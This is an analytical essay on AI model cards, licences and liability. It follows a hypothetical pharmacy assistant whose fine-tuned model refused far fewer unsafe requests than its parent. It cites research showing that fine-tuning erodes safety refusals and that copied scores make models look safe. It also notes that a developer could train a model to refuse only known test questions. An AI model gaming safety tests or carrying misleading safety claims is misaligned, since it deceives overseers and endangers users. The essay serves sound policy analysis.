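The ban on medical advice might have prevented the injury, but it disappeared with the licence label, as restrictive terms usually do. Partnership on AI distinguishes intentional misuse from reckless use by misguided or uninformed people. Licence restrictions mostly target intentional misuse. The pharmacy was at worst reckless, and would probably have obeyed the ban if it had known about it.

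### Why the safeguards ran out

The 95% score was true of Heron but not of Heron-Helpdesk. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much ordinary fine-tuning can change such a score. They fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two popular collections of 14,624 questions and answers, using versions without any safety-related questions. When given 440 unsafe requests, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more than the originals in every case.

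The researchers also repeated the training with different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that affect details of the process. In the most extreme case, two versions of the Meta model trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. The small firm therefore had to test the model it released, because it couldn't have worked out Heron-Helpdesk's score from Heron's, or even from that of another model it had trained in the same way.

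Fraser and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, so the new content or style of the data seems to cause most of the damage. Their main experiments used open models of only 1 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected. Researchers are also developing technical defences, which *GradShield* (2026) sorts into methods that strengthen a model before fine-tuning, constrain the fine-tuning itself or repair the model afterwards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a repair that needs no further training, but nothing in a model card or licence obliges the small firm to use any of these defences.

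Even if the firm had run a fresh test and truthfully reported that Heron-Helpdesk fulfilled 80% of unsafe requests, the pharmacy could still have used it, because documentation duties rarely come with a required standard of performance. Updates raise the same problem, and none of the ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues examined explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time.

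Developers write their own model cards, so they can easily reuse old risk assessments. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, analysed 450,000 model cards from July 2024 and found that 14% discussed risks. Of those, 96% contained risk text copied from a set of 2,672 cards. Some copying is reasonable, since a fine-tuned model often shares its parent's biases. But if developers copy the parent's risk section without running new tests, that section describes the parent rather than the fine-tuned model.

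The firm that changed the model's behaviour had the fewest legal duties. It used far too little computing power in fine-tuning to count as a provider under the European Commission's guidelines, and California's SB 53 covers only developers of the largest models. California's AB 2013 might require the firm to summarise its training data, but not to test anything. The pharmacy's assistant is not a high-risk system under EU law unless it counts as a medical device, and even then the high-risk duties would not start before August 2028. Partnership on AI warns that such a chain can leave some responsibilities with no one, and suggests that those who adapt models may deserve closer attention from policymakers as their part of the industry matures.

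None of the three instruments compensates the customer. The card gives her an email address, and OpenRAIL-M limits the licensor's liability to almost nothing. If a regulator fined one of the companies, she would receive none of the money.

Some of the gaps arose because a company followed one principle at the expense of another. The pharmacy deleted conversations to protect its customers' privacy, and so destroyed the best evidence of what the assistant had told the injured customer. Heron's provider published the weights so that outsiders could examine them, and can no longer withdraw the model. The small firm wanted a more helpful assistant, which meant fewer refusals. UNESCO recommends assessing such conflicts case by case. At the pharmacy, whoever chose the 30-day limit settled one of them, probably without thinking about injured customers.

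### Whether mandated disclosure works

Some legal scholars would have expected these documents to fail. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) criticised laws that require an experienced party to give an inexperienced one a standard set of information to help them choose. Its examples include loan terms, consent to surgery and online contracts. The paper, published in a law review in 2011, has become a standard criticism of this kind of regulation.

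Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that a disclosure law works only if a long series of unlikely things happen. Legislators must choose the right information and describe it clearly. Companies must interpret the law correctly, collect the data and present it honestly, although they may prefer not to. Recipients must then read the information, understand it and use it, and many people don't want to do that work. In one study, patients scored 80 out of 100 for wanting information about their treatment, but only 33 for wanting to make the decision themselves. Even someone who could master one disclosure receives far too many to master them all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure can do harm by replacing better regulation.

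Chae and colleagues reply that this criticism mostly concerns consumers, whereas model cards and licences are for technically capable developers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's own account of expertise gives the reply some support. They say experts learn from long experience to recognise patterns and break hard problems into simpler ones, which novices cannot do with the same information. A developer who has compared dozens of models can probably learn something useful from a table of test scores that would mean nothing to the pharmacy's customer.

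But developers are experts only in some things. The pharmacy's programmer may understand the training settings but not know whether a 95% refusal rate makes a model safe for questions about medicines. Developers also face too many disclosures. *Safety Direction Adapter* reports about 2,700 models that developers had derived from four small base models, and nobody choosing among them will read every card. Expertise also doesn't help with information that a card omits or has copied from another model.

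Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that expert readers protect everyone else by pushing companies to improve the product for all customers. One reason is that a company that wants to keep its few demanding customers can often identify them and give them a better deal privately. That seems likely with AI models too. A hospital group could negotiate for its own safety tests before buying, and a small pharmacy would never see the results. The customer with flu depends on the pharmacy's developer to read the model card for her, but the developer also wants a cheap model that answers questions.

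The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overlook many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. Restaurant hygiene grades are one example. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that prominent grades improved hygiene and led customers to choose cleaner restaurants. However, restaurants don't grade themselves and diners can understand a grade at a glance, while few model cards are written independently of the developer or are as easy to understand.

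The criticism is strongest against general warnings to the public, fairly strong against long voluntary model cards, and much weaker against operating logs and the technical files that the EU's AI Office can demand. The AI Office needs evidence to order changes or impose a fine, not to choose a product, and an investigator needs a log to find out what happened. The warning about disclosure replacing better rules applies to all four. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, urge policymakers to ask which problems need a meaningful response and what would help. In the pharmacy case, a duty to test the assistant on questions about medicines would probably have helped more than another page of documentation.

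### What readers do with documentation

Good evidence on whether documentation changes behaviour would make the debate easier to settle. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, observed that nobody yet knew how engineers would adopt and use such measures. Some experimental evidence now exists, but it comes mostly from artificial tasks.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, ran an experiment on Hugging Face in November 2022. They chose 42 fairly popular models with little or no documentation, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes to write. The researchers tracked downloads for three weeks before and after adding the cards, and compared them with downloads of 92 similar models that received no new card. Weekly downloads of the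 models with new cards rose moderately relative to the others.

This is evidence that people notice model cards, or at least that Hugging Face's users did in 2022. It also fits with a finding in *Learning From the Best* that the 1,000 most-downloaded models have better cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded, although that comparison can't show which causes which. But more downloads don't mean safer use, because the models had not changed and some of the new users may have had less suitable purposes than the old ones.

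Rao and colleagues came closer to measuring a decision. They asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two AI models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts, based on short descriptions. The participants then read about a real incident, such as a speech model that had invented violent language, along with information on each model's risks, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice with different models, once with the risk sections of the ordinary model cards and once with a fuller report that the researchers' software had generated.

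Among developers, 76% switched models after reading the ordinary cards and 82% after reading the fuller reports. Among designers, the figures were 62% and 70%. Three of the researchers scored the explanations and judged that developers also identified more risks and proposed more remedies with the fuller reports.

These percentages are surprisingly high, but they don't show that cards lead to better choices. The researchers deliberately picked models of similar quality, so there was no better model to switch to. All the participants had also read about an incident, which may have persuaded them more than the card did. The ordinary cards in the study also had unusually full risk sections, whereas most cards on Hugging Face don't discuss risks.

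Erlei and colleagues tested how members of the public respond to incomplete but truthful information. They gave 330 people 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin lesion was cancerous. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Some of the systems were poor, including a few that had high accuracy scores but low-quality training data, which would make them unreliable in use.

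One group saw only the systems' names, and another also saw the accuracy scores. The right-hand column shows the risk for someone who always picks a high-scoring system.

| Poor systems among the ten | Risk when picking at random | Risk when picking by accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 13% |
| 6 | 60% | 33% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% |

Participants who saw the scores delegated about as many decisions as the others but chose poor systems less often. They earned significantly more when three or six of the systems were poor, but not when nine were. A single truthful number can therefore help people who know little about AI, as long as most of the systems with good scores are good.

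Another group faced nine poor systems and one good one, and could always identify the good one because they saw both the accuracy and the quality of the training data. Although that system was right 90% of the time, they gave it only 58% of their decisions and earned about 20% less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues conclude that short, enforceable disclosures may work better than complete ones. That is plausible for consumers, but the researchers had made sure every score was true, and nobody does this for model cards.

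None of these studies observed people in their real work to see whether documentation prevented harm. Chae and colleagues list this as an open question and suggest comparing rates of misuse between well and poorly documented models. This comparison would be difficult because careful developers probably both write better cards and build safer models.

### The appearance of safety

Critics also fear that documentation makes unsafe models look safe. They call it "safetywashing" when a company publishes information or meets formal targets that do little to improve safety. The 95% figure on Heron-Helpdesk's card had that effect, although the firm may have copied it without thinking.

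Some of the evidence supports the charge. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is not for production use, in 89% of the limitations sections for the 100 most-downloaded models, compared with 12% for all models. Disclaimers may help a developer avoid blame, but readers learn little from them about when a model fails. The download experiment is also a little worrying, because better descriptions attracted more users to models that were no safer than before.

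*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a secondary-school student's survey of 52 people, provides much weaker evidence. It reports that some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. But its question about how much "the disclaimer" had influenced them evidently didn't measure much, because the average rating was 3.12 out of 5 for texts with no disclaimer and 3.26 for texts with one at the top.

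By contrast, Rao and colleagues found that developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice of model after reading about the risks. The incident may again partly explain this, but specific information about failures doesn't seem to have reassured them. The danger probably comes more from vague warnings and unexplained scores than from documentation itself.

Chae and colleagues argue that selective disclosure would be harder to sustain if a developer's model card, use policy and licence all had to agree. Requiring agreement would expose some contradictions, such as a card that recommends a use the licence forbids. But because the same developer writes all three documents, someone else would have to test the model to expose a false test result.

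### Audits and platform checks

In a third-party audit, an outsider assesses the model instead of the developer. Partnership on AI recommends that providers give independent researchers controlled access before release and keep a record of the methods, results and limitations. It also suggests that providers fine-tune an open model themselves to find out how badly it can behave. If Heron's provider had paid an auditor to run this test, the model card could have included a warning that the refusal rate drops sharply after ordinary customer-service training.

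Giving outside auditors access to an unreleased model carries some security risk, and auditors who depend on developers for work have a reason to be lenient. The biggest difficulty is the cost of auditing so many models. Reviewing the documents of all 2,700 models derived from the four small base models would cost about €8 million, not including any testing. That assumes €3,000 per model, the low end of the European Commission's estimate for certain high-risk systems. It makes more sense to audit the most widely used base models and the products that can injure people, and to find a cheaper check for the models in between.

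Hosting platforms could provide this. Hugging Face, for example, could test every derived model with more than a certain number of downloads on the same set of unsafe requests, and show the result beside the parent's. The pharmacy would then have seen that Heron-Helpdesk refused far fewer requests than Heron. This check would also cover small firms that fall below every legal threshold, and the platform could repeat it for each new version.

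Checking whether information is present is already easy to automate. *Safety Direction Adapter* used a language model to answer four yes-or-no questions about the documentation of about 1,300 derived models, covering the task, training method, dataset and safety. Checking whether the information is true takes more work, because the platform has to run each model and use a program to judge the answers. The program that Fraser and colleagues used sometimes gave different verdicts from human judges. Their test had ten requests in each of 44 categories, so even a category on medical advice would have been far too small to approve a model for a pharmacy.

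Platform checks would also give a private company considerable power over which models people can find. A developer who disliked a result could move the model to another site, and one who knew the questions could train the model to refuse only those. These drawbacks seem acceptable if the platform only displays the score. They would be more serious if it removed every model that scored below some limit, since a model without safeguards can be useful to researchers.

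### Required performance and liability

A minimum performance standard would let a regulator reject a perfectly documented model. Chae and colleagues suggest stricter disclosure and licensing duties for more capable models, perhaps based on computing power, test scores or how widely people use them. For the pharmacy, a rule based on how the model is used would be better. An assistant that answers questions about medicines could be required to pass a test on dangerous drug combinations, regardless of which model it used or how little computing power went into it.

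The work by Fraser and colleagues shows how hard a fair pass mark would be to apply. When they gave the same model the same test five times, the scores differed, and they differed more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A regulator would therefore need several runs and a rule for combining them. Differences between random seeds partly reflect real differences between models, which repeating the test on one model doesn't remove, so each released version would need its own test. A pass mark also encourages developers to train for the test, and it could exclude a small firm that can't afford repeated testing. A pass mark is easiest to justify where a wrong answer can injure someone and experts agree on the right one, as they do about taking too much paracetamol.

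Liability rules, by contrast, require compensation after an injury and leave companies to decide how to prevent it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms.

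The pharmacy's customer would still face two obstacles. The duty to hand over evidence covers only what a company has, and the pharmacy has deleted the conversation. The pharmacy could also argue that it gave her bad information, not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A court might well distinguish an assistant, which generates its own answers, from a newspaper column, but the question seems to be open.

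In May 2025 a US federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction when letting product liability claims go ahead against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a mother blamed for her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

The EU directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the four-person firm gave Heron-Helpdesk away on that basis, the pharmacy alone might have to pay. That would protect hobbyists from ruinous claims and give the pharmacy a strong reason to test a free model before using it. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a job applicant whom a recruitment program had unfairly rejected. The European Commission proposed a separate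 law to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

Liability can also make model cards and logs more valuable, because a company can show a judge a dated test report. But a company that suspects its model would fail may prefer not to test it unless the law requires it to, because a report of a bad result could help the other side in court.
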